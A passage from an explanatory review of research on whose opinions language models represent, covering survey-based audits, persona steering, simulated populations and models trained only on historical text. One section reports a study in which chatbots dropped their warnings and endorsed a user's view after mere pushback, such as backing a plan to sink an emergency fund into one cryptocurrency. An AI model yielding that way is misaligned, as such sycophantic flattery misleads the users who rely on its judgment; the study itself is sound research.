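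However, stated percentages show what a model can report about a population, not which answer it gives by default. A model might correctly report that 40% of a town opposes a bypass, yet it may favour the same side every time a resident asks whether to support it. Next-word probabilities are a bad guide to what a model can report about public opinion, but they determine what it writes. An auditor can ask for percentages to test whether a model can describe Kenyans' opinions, but needs to sample ordinary answers to learn what it tells Kenyans.

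### Which groups, and compared with what?

The auditor's choice of comparison can also change the result. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared models' answers with those from 66 countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 for similarity to Chile, one of its best results. But the average of all the countries' answers was even closer to Chile's, so the high score partly reflects how typical Chilean answers are. An auditor who ranks countries without such a baseline can mistake a typical country for a favoured one.

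Auditors have the least human survey data for some of the societies where a model's Western default is likely to fit worst. Daryani and colleagues found that missing World Values Survey items were concentrated among politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. They could use only 8 of the 13 components of the cultural map for Iraq, and 10 for China and Egypt.

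The auditor also has to decide what counts as a match. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, found that prompt changes that help a model predict individuals can make its overall spread of answers less accurate. According to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026), earlier studies treated each question separately. A model could therefore match the share of people who oppose abortion and the share who want higher welfare spending, yet combine the two views in a way hardly any real person does.

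People also belong to several groups at once, and samples shrink quickly when an auditor combines them. Iraq's latest World Values Survey sample has 1,200 people. Suppose half are women, a quarter of those are under 30, a third of those live in the countryside, and a tenth of those belong to a particular minority. The sample falls from 1,200 to 600, 150, 50 and finally 5. For a simple random sample, the margin of error on a 50–50 question is roughly

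0.98 / √n,

or 3 percentage points for the whole sample and 14 points for the 50 young rural women. With 5 people, an estimate is practically useless. Getting the margin down to 3 points for the smallest group would take about 1,070 of its members, which means interviewing over 250,000 Iraqis at random or deliberately seeking out the group. A model will answer for any combination of traits that an auditor types in, but often there will be no human data to check it against.

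### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions with fixed options | How far a model's answers are from a sampled population's | Sensitive to the order and format of the options |
| Stated percentages | What a model can report about a population's views | May differ from the answers users get |
| Free-text answers | The advice and arguments users actually read | Somebody, often another model, must judge which way each text leans |
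| Fit to a population's own writing | Whose writing the model predicts well | Measures familiarity, not agreement |
| Tracing answers to training documents | Which texts probably contributed to an answer | Requires the training data, and the texts seldom identify their authors |

Free-text answers are the most realistic test of a chatbot, but they aren't necessarily more consistent than fixed-option answers. In *AuAu*, models' scores under the two option orders correlated at 0.73 for free-text answers and 0.93 for fixed-option answers.

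Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, avoided asking questions altogether. They gave models English tweets from around 927 airports and measured how well the models predicted each word. The usual measure is perplexity, which is based on the same next-word loss that pretraining minimises:

perplexity = e^(average loss).

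A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. To keep the topics comparable, every sample contained one tweet for each of the same 250 common words. The 86,186 samples came from 130 countries.

The models, three sizes each of Meta's OPT and the multilingual BLOOM, predicted tweets from North America and the United Kingdom best and those from South and Southeast Asia worst. Making the models larger changed little, and the two families had largely the same weaknesses despite different training data. Unexpectedly, BLOOM predicted English tweets from Argentina and Mongolia better than tweets from Australia. Results could also vary widely within a country. The standard deviation between locations was 0.19 in the United Kingdom, 1.29 in India and 1.96 in Indonesia, measured in standard deviations of all the samples.

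Dunn and colleagues took this as evidence against using a single model for every population. The study reveals something about training data that developers haven't described, and its results can't be affected by the choice of answer options. But high perplexity may come from unfamiliar grammar or local place names. A model could also predict tweets from Delhi perfectly and still express the opinions of someone in Denver to every user. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which an auditor may not be able to get for a commercial chatbot.

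Tracing works in the opposite direction, from an answer back to the training data. The simplest version searches the data for long passages that match the answer word for word. This can expose copying, but a common phrase may have thousands of sources. A more ambitious version estimates how the answer would change if a document had been missing:

influence of document d on answer y = ln P(y | all the data) − ln P(y | all the data except d).

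Retraining a large model once per document is infeasible, so researchers have to approximate each document's effect. Opinions are hard to trace because they rarely depend on any one document. In the earlier example, where group B wrote 10% of the text, removing all of B's writing would raise the chance of a yes from 65% to 70%. If B wrote a million documents, each one accounts for about five millionths of a percentage point. An auditor would learn more by tracing whole categories of documents, such as everything from one country's newspapers.

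### What an audit of one topic would need

Suppose an auditor wants to know whose perspective a chatbot gives on abortion, which was the least reliable question in Nguyen and Ahmad's study. The developer would need to provide:

- The training text about abortion in searchable form, with the source, language and date of each document where known, and a record of what each filter removed. Text written by another model should carry that model's name.
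- The sample answers, rater comparisons and written principles that bear on abortion, along with the raters' instructions. The raters' countries and religions would help too, if they had agreed to share them.
- A copy of the model from each stage of training, with access to its word probabilities, so that the auditor can see when a leaning appeared.
- The exact version and standing instructions that the public uses, and an anonymised sample of what people really ask about abortion. A woman who asks where she can get one is not asking a survey question.

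The auditor would then choose the groups, collect enough human answers from each and fix the prompts in advance. The auditor could use the stage at which a leaning appeared to decide whether to look first at the pretraining text or at the raters and their instructions. The finding would still apply only to those groups, those prompts and that version of the model.

Developers could share all this in confidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a shift towards private disclosure of information about models' effects. Private access might be enough for a good audit, and it would better protect users and raters. But outsiders would have to trust the auditor's choice of groups, and a community the auditor left out might be unable to find out how well the model represents it.

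## Can one model represent many groups when asked to?

A user who distrusts a chatbot's default answers can ask the same model to answer from another perspective or to present several. If this works well, a skewed default matters less and communities have less need for separate models.

### The case for one flexible model

A shared model learns from the writing of many populations, and pretraining rewards it for distinguishing how each one writes when the text gives clues about its source. Much of this variety seems to remain after post-training. In the five-country study, models gave many more traditional answers when asked for diverse values than they did by default.

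Steering also takes only a few extra words in a prompt, such as "Answer as if you are from Kenya", while a separate Kenyan model needs its own data, training and upkeep. Small groups that could never pay for their own model can still ask a shared one for their view. Users can also compare views in one reply. Someone deciding whether to move an elderly parent into a care home could ask for a Confucian, a Catholic and a secular liberal opinion. If three separate models gave those opinions, they might differ because one model is better than another rather than because the values differ.

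So far, general models also predict people's survey answers at least as well as some local models. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four large models with Jais-2-8B for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None of the three local models beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash at predicting how people in the relevant countries answer the World Values Survey. The local models were much smaller, so the result applies to the models available today, not to local training in general.

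### Three ways to get another perspective

The most common method is the persona prompt, which specifies an identity without changing the model itself. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and found that these prompts differ in how they introduce the persona and how they convey its identity. A prompt can assign a role ("You are a Hispanic woman"), describe a third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or stage an interview in which the respondent has already stated their race and gender. It can convey the identity in ordinary words, in the categories of a survey form, or through a name such as Ms. Garcia.

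Group-conditioned tuning does change the model. Developers attach a group's name to each training question and train the model to reproduce that group's answers. In the earlier example of groups A and B, a model trained without labels minimized its loss by predicting a 65% chance of yes for everyone. With labels, it minimizes its loss by predicting 70% for A and 20% for B.

Training one model to represent many groups requires survey answers from every group, and the training has to carry over to new questions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, tested a training method by Cao and colleagues on 1,191 poll questions that the models had not trained on. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and real answers in each country, where 0 is a perfect match. Compared with only naming the country in the prompt, tuning cut the distance from 0.327 to 0.217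 for Mistral-7B but raised it from 0.394 to 0.539 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The third method is a multi-view answer, in which the model gives several positions in one reply or a program combines several answers. Some systems get the separate views from modules trained on text from particular communities, while others prompt one model repeatedly.

### What developers' rules ask for

Developers' published rules mostly favour presenting multiple views on contested questions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends "offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of actively promoting its own views". Anthropic reasons that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The document also condemns deliberately vague answers given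 to avoid controversy.

For politics, Anthropic also holds Claude to the Ideological Turing Test, which means Claude should be able to argue for most viewpoints, "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support".

OpenAI sets a default that users can change. thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists two relevant rules from the February 2025 version of the company's guidelines: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), says its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common in political questions.

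Models may not follow such rules. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All of these models now have successors. The scores also don't show that people on each side recognise their own views in the answers, which is what the Ideological Turing Test requires.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude isn't lying when it plays a part at a user's request, because both of them know the words aren't Claude's own opinion. The answer is honest, but it can still portray the group inaccurately.

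### Why a group's name can bring out an outsider's impression

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024; journal version 2025) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that persona prompts have a built-in weakness. Since web text rarely identifies its author, a sighted person may well have written a passage that contains the words "a blind person". The label is therefore a weaker cue to what blind people write than to what others write about them.

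Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose outsiders wrote three quarters of the passages that name a group. In reality 20% of its members hold some opinion, but outsiders portray them as holding it 60% of the time. A model that matches the text will put the figure at

0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.50,

which is much closer to the outsiders' impression than to the truth.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models, including GPT-4, then answered 100 times for each identity, and the researchers checked whether the models' answers were more like those of actual group members or those of people imagining the group.

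One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of these comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the figures were 15, 27 and 32 out of 48, in the same order. The effect disappeared when the models judged whether messages were offensive, because naming an identity barely changed their answers.

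Wang and colleagues suggest that White people top that list because they rarely mention their own race, so most text written "as a White person" comes from other people. The problem is different for blind and non-binary people, whom others discuss a great deal. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to fully see the crowds at the border.

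If labels cause the problem, using names instead of labels should help, because a name often appears at the top of a text that its owner wrote. Prompts with names such as Darnell Pierre usually did bring the models' answers closer to those of Black participants, both men and women, though not all the way. But no name identifies its owner as blind or non-binary, so names can't help with two of the groups that the models portrayed worst.

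Lutz and colleagues found something similar in five newer open models. Names and the interview format reduced stereotyping and brought survey answers closer to those of real groups. Larger models were no better at this, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse than OLMo-2-7B. The prompts were all in English, but the models wrote up to 10.5% of the self-descriptions and social media profiles for Hispanic personas in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group.

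Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave a narrower range of answers than people did on every question. For example, non-binary personas repeatedly described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored, while one human participant explained that they used both "he" and "they". Post-training is a likelier cause than next-word prediction, to which Wang and colleagues attribute the narrowing, because the narrowing that Ziaei measured began at instruction tuning.

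Some users of persona prompts only want variety, for example to find the flaws in a new product, and they don't need demographic labels. Each of the four models could reach its widest range of answers without them, and random details such as owning a cat named George usually worked best.

### Playing a Kenyan and predicting one

These experiments used models from 2023. In July 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues tested steering on newer models, using 13 combinations of language and country. They compared three ways of mentioning a country: "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" and "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" When the prompt was in English and named no country, the average gap between the model's answers and the country's was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each prompt reduced that gap.

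| Model | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The best prompts closed only about a fifth of the gap, though no single answer could close all of it. Gemini's prediction score also excludes the 21% of questions where it gave no usable answer.

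GPT-5.4 was better at predicting people than at role-playing them in all 13 combinations. It had information about each country that the persona prompt didn't bring out. A researcher can ask for predictions instead, but this doesn't help a user who wants advice from within a tradition. A forecast that most Jordanians would put security before freedom doesn't explain how a Jordanian might reason about a particular law.

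The improvement was greatest on questions about religion and science, where GPT-5.4's gap fell by 0.187 when it made predictions. Trust in institutions and attitudes to democracy were much harder to predict. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust institutions and missed the unusually high trust that surveys record in China. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States barely improved, and Qwen's got worse. We would expect this if the models draw on broad, well-known contrasts between countries. Such contrasts are often right, as many stereotypes are, but they don't help much with differences that few people write about.

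In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering works equally well for everyone. They gave nine older open models descriptions of people in 59 countries, such as a woman aged 18 to 24 in Iraq, and compared the models' predicted spread of answers with the spread in the World Values Survey. The models simulated people in richer countries with more internet use more accurately.

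The countries' scores differed modestly, with a standard deviation of 3% to 5% of their mean, depending on the model. But averaging over 160 questions can hide large errors on individual ones. More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate of the nine models, predicted about 40% for both. On more than half of the questions, its simulated Iraqis' answers were closer to those of real Americans than to those of real Iraqis.

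Jian and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Prompting in the local language usually helped, sometimes dramatically. When Qwen2.5-72B had to choose between freedom and security on behalf of Jordanians, it gave freedom a probability of 100% in English. In Arabic it gave security 79%, close to the real figure of 90%. But the Llama 3 models got worse in Arabic.
- Further training on text in six languages raised average accuracy for each language. For Arabic, the results ranged from a 1.2% loss in Jordan to a 3.4% gain in Morocco.
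- Preference tuning brought no consistent improvement in accuracy or equality.
- Adding the same group's real answers to three related survey questions worked best. It made nearly all the models more accurate and more even across countries, and roughly halved the inequality between countries for GLM-4-9B.

The last remedy depends on survey data, so it can't help a community that nobody has surveyed. A model is also likely to have the least information about those communities.

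### 640 simulated Koreans

Steering could still represent a whole population accurately if the errors for individual personas cancelled out. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September with 640 Korean personas, each with a short life story and balanced as a group by sex, age, education and region. Six models, including GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5, used the personas to answer eight policy questions from national surveys.

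The errors didn't cancel out. Across the six models, the share of personas choosing an option differed from the share of real Koreans who chose it by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points. On housing, 98% of GPT-6 Sol's personas preferred easier loans to reserving homes for young families, compared with 53% of real Koreans. Based on the published figures, GPT-6 Sol's personas missed the national results by an average of 31 points, while predicting a 50–50 split on every question would have missed them by only 9.

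GPT-6 Sol's personas were no better at reproducing differences between groups. When one group in the survey favoured an option more than another, the personas showed the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, the opposite direction in 51 and a tie in 10. Adding sex, age, education and region to the prompt reduced the average error from 41 points to 30, but adding the life story reduced it no further. The personas were also more alike than real people. On the original questionnaires, two personas with the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

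Jang and colleagues then used a real public debate as a test. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers gave each model the records of 498 people from the first survey, including their party, and had it simulate their discussions in groups of six. Among real panellists who took a side, support for resuming was 57% at the start and 59% at the end. The simulated panels started anywhere from 29% to 89%, and all six ended with a majority against. All six models could state the panel's real recommendation when asked directly, so they weren't short of that fact. (On this issue they did usually identify which groups were more supportive, perhaps because the records included party.)

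Much of the apparent persuasion in the simulated discussions didn't depend on hearing anybody else. The simulated citizens answered one another, gave reasons and often changed sides. But when the researchers hid the other speakers' contributions, the simulated panels ended up within 9 points of where they had ended after a discussion.

### Demographic Pluralism and its weights

The method that gives Wu and colleagues' paper its name, also from September 2026, is a more careful way to build a population from one model. It doesn't ask each persona for a single choice. For a given question and country, it works as follows:

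1. A language model picks the traits that matter for the question. Age and gender always count, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
2. The program combines these traits into groups and estimates each group's share of the population by multiplying the shares of its traits. If half of a country's people are women, 20% are over 65 and 30% are Catholic, older Catholic women get 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 3%. A language model then removes implausible combinations.
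3. A model writes several different perspectives for each group, so that no single persona has to stand for all its members.
4. A model estimates the probability of every answer from each perspective. The program averages these within each group and then across groups.

On 28,763 combinations of country and question, Qwen3-14B's distance from real opinion was 0.408 when the prompt only named the country, 0.337 with Modular Pluralism (an earlier method that uses community modules), and 0.276 with the new method. Across four models and two sets of questions, the new method had 8.4% to 26.4% less error than Modular Pluralism, and it needed no survey answers for training.

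Multiplying the shares is correct only if the traits are independent, and they often aren't. In a country where older people are more often Catholic, the 3% would be too low. Yet correct weights may not have helped much, because the method did slightly better when every group counted equally. With Qwen3-14B, the distance was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights.

That result is strange because a nation's opinion is by definition the average of its groups' opinions, weighted by size. If the predictions for each group were right, accurate population weights would give the most accurate total. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain why counting those groups less improved the total. The method also reduced the error for subgroups whose answers the researchers reconstructed, so its groups aren't arbitrary. But the weighting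 result shows that an accurate national total doesn't prove the predictions for each group are accurate.

### Covering the views that exist

A model can fail to match a population and still do well at Overton pluralism, which requires it to present every reasonable view, but not in proportion to how many people hold each one. In the Korean debates, the simulated citizens nearly doubled their number of distinct reasons over three rounds, and most gave reasons for both sides. Jang and colleagues suggest using such debates to find arguments for people to consider. They had no record of the arguments that real Koreans make, so they couldn't check whether the simulated citizens had missed any.

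A long list of views isn't enough to show coverage. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model may give many different answers because it is uncertain, and some of the views may have no human supporters. They want evidence that people hold or accept each view as described. A narrow answer may be right when the population largely agrees.

A view can also be missing from an answer when the model has all the relevant facts. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (Sun, Chen and Jiang, October 2026) studied nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's southwestern border. One is the Hani, whose relatives in Thailand are called Akha. For each community, the researchers asked 11 open questions in English and Chinese, and separately asked a yes-or-no question about each underlying fact. They looked for "identity ossification", meaning answers that reduced a cross-border identity to a single national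 one.

It appeared in 10 of GPT-5.1's 99 English answers and 62 of DeepSeek-V3.2's 99 Chinese answers. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani and Akha share a culture, then denied any cross-border connection when asked an open question about that culture. Overall, whether a model answered the factual question correctly made no significant difference to its open answers. On a scale from 4 to 12, where higher scores mean a fuller cross-border account, the open answers averaged 8.50 when the model had answered the factual question correctly and 8.35 when it hadn't. Three other models also showed no link between the two.

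A language model did most of the scoring, though its scores agreed fairly well with those of one qualified person per community. The effect of Chinese may also be specific to this case, because China officially classifies all nine communities as national minorities and Chinese has a ready-made label for each.

Relying on users to correct a model's default by asking has a serious flaw, because steering helps most when users already know which perspective is missing. Someone who knows about the Akha can ask how they are related to the Hani, but someone who doesn't will read a fluent account of a Chinese minority and have no reason to ask for anything else.

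### When the user pushes back

The three aims concern a model's answers as a set, but people see those answers one conversation at a time. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka argued that pluralism also has to hold within each conversation. A model that agrees with everyone could pass a test of distributional pluralism, because it expresses every view in the right proportion across all its users, even though each user hears only their own opinion.

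They want a model to do three things in a conversation about values. It should mark the limits of any view it presents (scoping), point out when the user's view conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence (signalling), and change its position only for a reason (repair). In their example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns against the plan, then endorses it after the user complains that the model is too cautious. Together the two replies cover both views, but the second gives the user approval without any new argument.

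To see how common this is, they wrote 198 two-message conversations in which the user makes a claim about a contested matter and then repeats it more forcefully without new evidence. Three independent annotators judged the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of the conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. When Claude changed position, the annotators thought it had a proper reason 18% of the time and had simply yielded 49% of the time. The rest were mixed. Both models held firm most often on questions with a checkable answer and gave way most often on personal and professional ones.

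Their overall measure is less reliable. It multiplies the three behaviours:

score = scoping × signalling × repair,

where the first two are 0 or 1 and the third is 0, 0.5 or 1. A model that holds its position for good reasons therefore scores 0 if it doesn't also repeat that its view is partial. The reported average for Claude is 0.21, but this doesn't fit the definition. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies included scoping, so the average over all the conversations can't be higher than 0.116.

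Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative. The prompts were a deliberate stress test, and both models are now old. In a third of the conversations the user's claim was broadly correct, so some movement towards it may have been reasonable. They also recognise that someone must decide what counts as a good reason. An annotator who only accepts published research would penalise a model for changing its view after hearing about a user's experience or an Indigenous tradition of knowledge.

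Their standard can also conflict with steerable pluralism. A Catholic who asks for a Catholic view of a family dispute doesn't want a secular objection in every paragraph, and a model that stays within the requested tradition isn't giving in to pressure. But the cryptocurrency user asked for the model's own judgment and then pressured it to change that judgment. Anthropic's distinction between playing a part and making a sincere claim helps separate these cases. A model can argue faithfully from a perspective the user has chosen and still refuse to withdraw its own warning merely because the user dislikes it.

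## Do models trained only on old texts represent the past better?

A user can ask a chatbot to answer as a Kenyan or as a Victorian, but there is no survey of Victorians to check its answers against. Some researchers have therefore trained period models on old texts alone. Training one from scratch takes far more work than writing a prompt, so it makes sense only if general models can't answer from a period's perspective when prompted.

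### Which period does a general model answer from?

Survey records exist for recent decades. Daryani and colleagues compared Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 with World Values Survey results from 40 countries, each with three or four waves between about 1999 and 2023. The researchers prompted the models to estimate what percentage of a country's people would give each answer to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, then plotted the results. When the prompt named a country but no year, the estimates put it an average of 0.15 to 0.24 units from its position in the latest survey. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so these estimates were fairly accurate.

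The researchers then matched each answer to the wave it most resembled. On average, that wave was 4.5 years older than the latest one for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude. These lags mean less than they seem to, because an error in placing a country can add to the lag but can't reduce it below zero. With three or four waves per country, picking one at random would select the latest between a quarter and a third of the time. Claude's answers matched the latest wave for 36% of countries and GPT's for 42%, compared with about 57% for Gemini and Qwen. Averaged across countries, every model's answers fit the latest wave best, so the models lean towards recent attitudes, but "seven years behind" is too precise a description of Claude.

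The evidence on change is stronger. Ten countries had moved across the map in a clear direction, but when the prompts named the survey years, the models moved these countries only 45% to 68% as far as the surveys did. In six others, including Japan and Zimbabwe, values had moved one way and then turned back. The four models reproduced this reversal in 4 of 24 cases, two for Japan and one each for Indonesia and Jordan. Claude placed Zimbabwe's reversal at the right survey but moved the country only 19% of the real distance.

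Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, found the same weakness in individual questions. They collected 10,360 pairs of results from 72 countries, where each pair covers one question that a country's people answered in an earlier and a later year. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3, predicted the spread of answers for both years. The researchers measured the distance between two spreads much as Santurkar's team did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

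share of change captured = distance between the two predictions / distance between the two real results.

For example, Bangladeshis rated army rule on a four-point scale in 1996 and 2018. The share choosing "very good" rose by 12.1 percentage points, the share choosing at least "fairly good" by 32.2, and the share choosing anything better than "very bad" by 31.3. The distance between the two years' answers is the average of these three changes, about 0.25. A model whose predictions for the two years were 0.10 apart would capture 40% of the change.

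All six models typically captured less than the full change, and they captured a smaller share of larger changes. For at least 80% of the pairs where attitudes had shifted noticeably, both of a model's predictions were closer to one year's results than to the other's. Naming the year in the prompt improved between 20% and 44% of predictions, depending on the model, and made about as many worse. It helped all six models on average only when the prompt named the earlier year and attitudes had changed a lot since then.

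Accuracy also varied by region. On World Values Survey questions where attitudes had changed substantially, the models predicted both years accurately for 35% of country–question pairs in Western countries, but only 16% in the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. These figures overstate the models' accuracy because Saha and colleagues had dropped the quarter of pairs that each model predicted worst.

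### Can prompting or fine-tuning reproduce 1914?

For periods before opinion surveys existed, researchers have to compare models with surviving texts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) began with the simplest method. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then dated the continuations using a smaller model they had trained to estimate when a text was published.

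GPT-4o's continuations mostly looked like twenty-first-century prose. Their estimated dates diverged from those of real passages by 0.310, where 0 means the dates are spread identically. GPT-4o did slightly worse, at 0.350, when given twenty examples of period prose instead of one. The researchers also trained a small model, GPT-1914, on books from 1880 to 1914, at an estimated computing cost of $1,440. It scored 0.006, but fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 period passages did just as well, at 0.002.

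People were better than the dating model at telling imitations from real period text. The researchers picked 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus rather than a vitamin deficiency. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on some of the passages and had it answer questions about the others. Experts then saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the fine-tuned model's answers had been as convincing as the real passages, each would have received half of their combined 86%, or 43%.

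In an earlier test, experts judged single answers without a real passage for comparison. They called 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, but found the task hard and often had to look things up. Part of the difficulty was judging attitudes, such as whether a passage was ethnocentric enough for 1914.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text. However, the experts never judged GPT-1914, so the evidence for pretraining comes from the dating test and the failure of the alternatives. GPT-1914 was also too small to write sensibly. Its output on photography included the phrase "the exposure must not exceed one second at least".

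### How talkie-1930 was made

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a much larger period model, talkie-1930, which appeared in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. The cutoff follows American copyright law, under which works from 1930 and earlier are now free to use.

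They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, the collection of web text discussed earlier. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the model's download page, the twin has the same architecture as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computation. Differences between the two should therefore come from their training data. Talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

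Some of the remaining gap probably comes from scanning errors. Software had to convert images of the printed pages into text, and older software often garbles the words. In talkie's copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Dorothy" comes out as "Dor(|tliy". In controlled experiments, models trained on such text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but Levine and colleagues found that it tends to insert modern facts.

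Later knowledge also got in through misdated documents and through modern introductions or footnotes to old books. The makers trained a classifier to find and remove documents containing anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his New Deal laws. The full version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

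Post-training was a different problem because there are no chatbot conversations from 1930 to learn from. Levine and colleagues began with question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference tuning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of human raters, and Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Training on modern models' ratings and replies influenced talkie's style, and no filter on the pretraining text could have prevented that. Levine and colleagues acknowledge this influence and report that the smaller version answered in listicles after preference tuning.

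### Keeping later knowledge out

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this influence in TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Apart from a few spelling repairs, each sample answer used in post-training could contain only words from one historical passage and common function words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote the first thousand questions for these answers, and TypewriterLM's base model, fine-tuned on those, wrote questions for nearly 288,000 more. The word restriction kept modern phrasing out of the answers, though modern judgment still affected the questions and the selection of examples.

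To check for leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several period models about historical events from before and after their cutoffs. No model gave a correct account, with the right year, of more than 0.1% of later events. But the best-performing version of TypewriterLM could do this for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for the tuned talkie. A model that gets so few of the earlier events right would probably also miss most of the later events that had slipped into its training text. The test can't detect leaked attitudes at all, because nobody has a dated list of social values.

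Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to how libraries date periodicals. A journal's catalogue entry may give the year of its first issue, so a volume from the 1960s can be mislabelled as a nineteenth-century text.

Dating is harder still where texts carry no publication date. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese whose training texts were meant to stop at 1840, around the start of the First Opium War. For the first version, Liu dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502 to 557. The resulting corpus had very little text from after 1644, when the Qing dynasty began, yet contained twentieth-century material.

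For the second version, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 classify 9,643 books by their titles, categories and opening characters, and then removed passages containing later names and dates. A search for other signs of later writing still found at least four books that probably date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Liu also tested the model itself, on court annals that historians compiled long after 1840. Some passages are harder for any model to predict, so Liu divided the model's average loss by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B. The result was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, and

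1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38.

Modern general models scored between 0.99 and 1.01 on this comparison, so the period model does predict later events unusually poorly. But its predictions began to worsen decades before 1840, the year in its name, probably mainly because the court chronicles in its training text stop at 1820.

### Chronologic and the likelihood of authentic answers

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of period models and general ones in *Chronologic*. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. They drew books at random from a large library collection, excluded famous authors whose work commercial models might have memorised, and then added less common voices, such as female authors, a formerly enslaved man, and writers whose English books came out in Bombay, Dublin or Tokyo.

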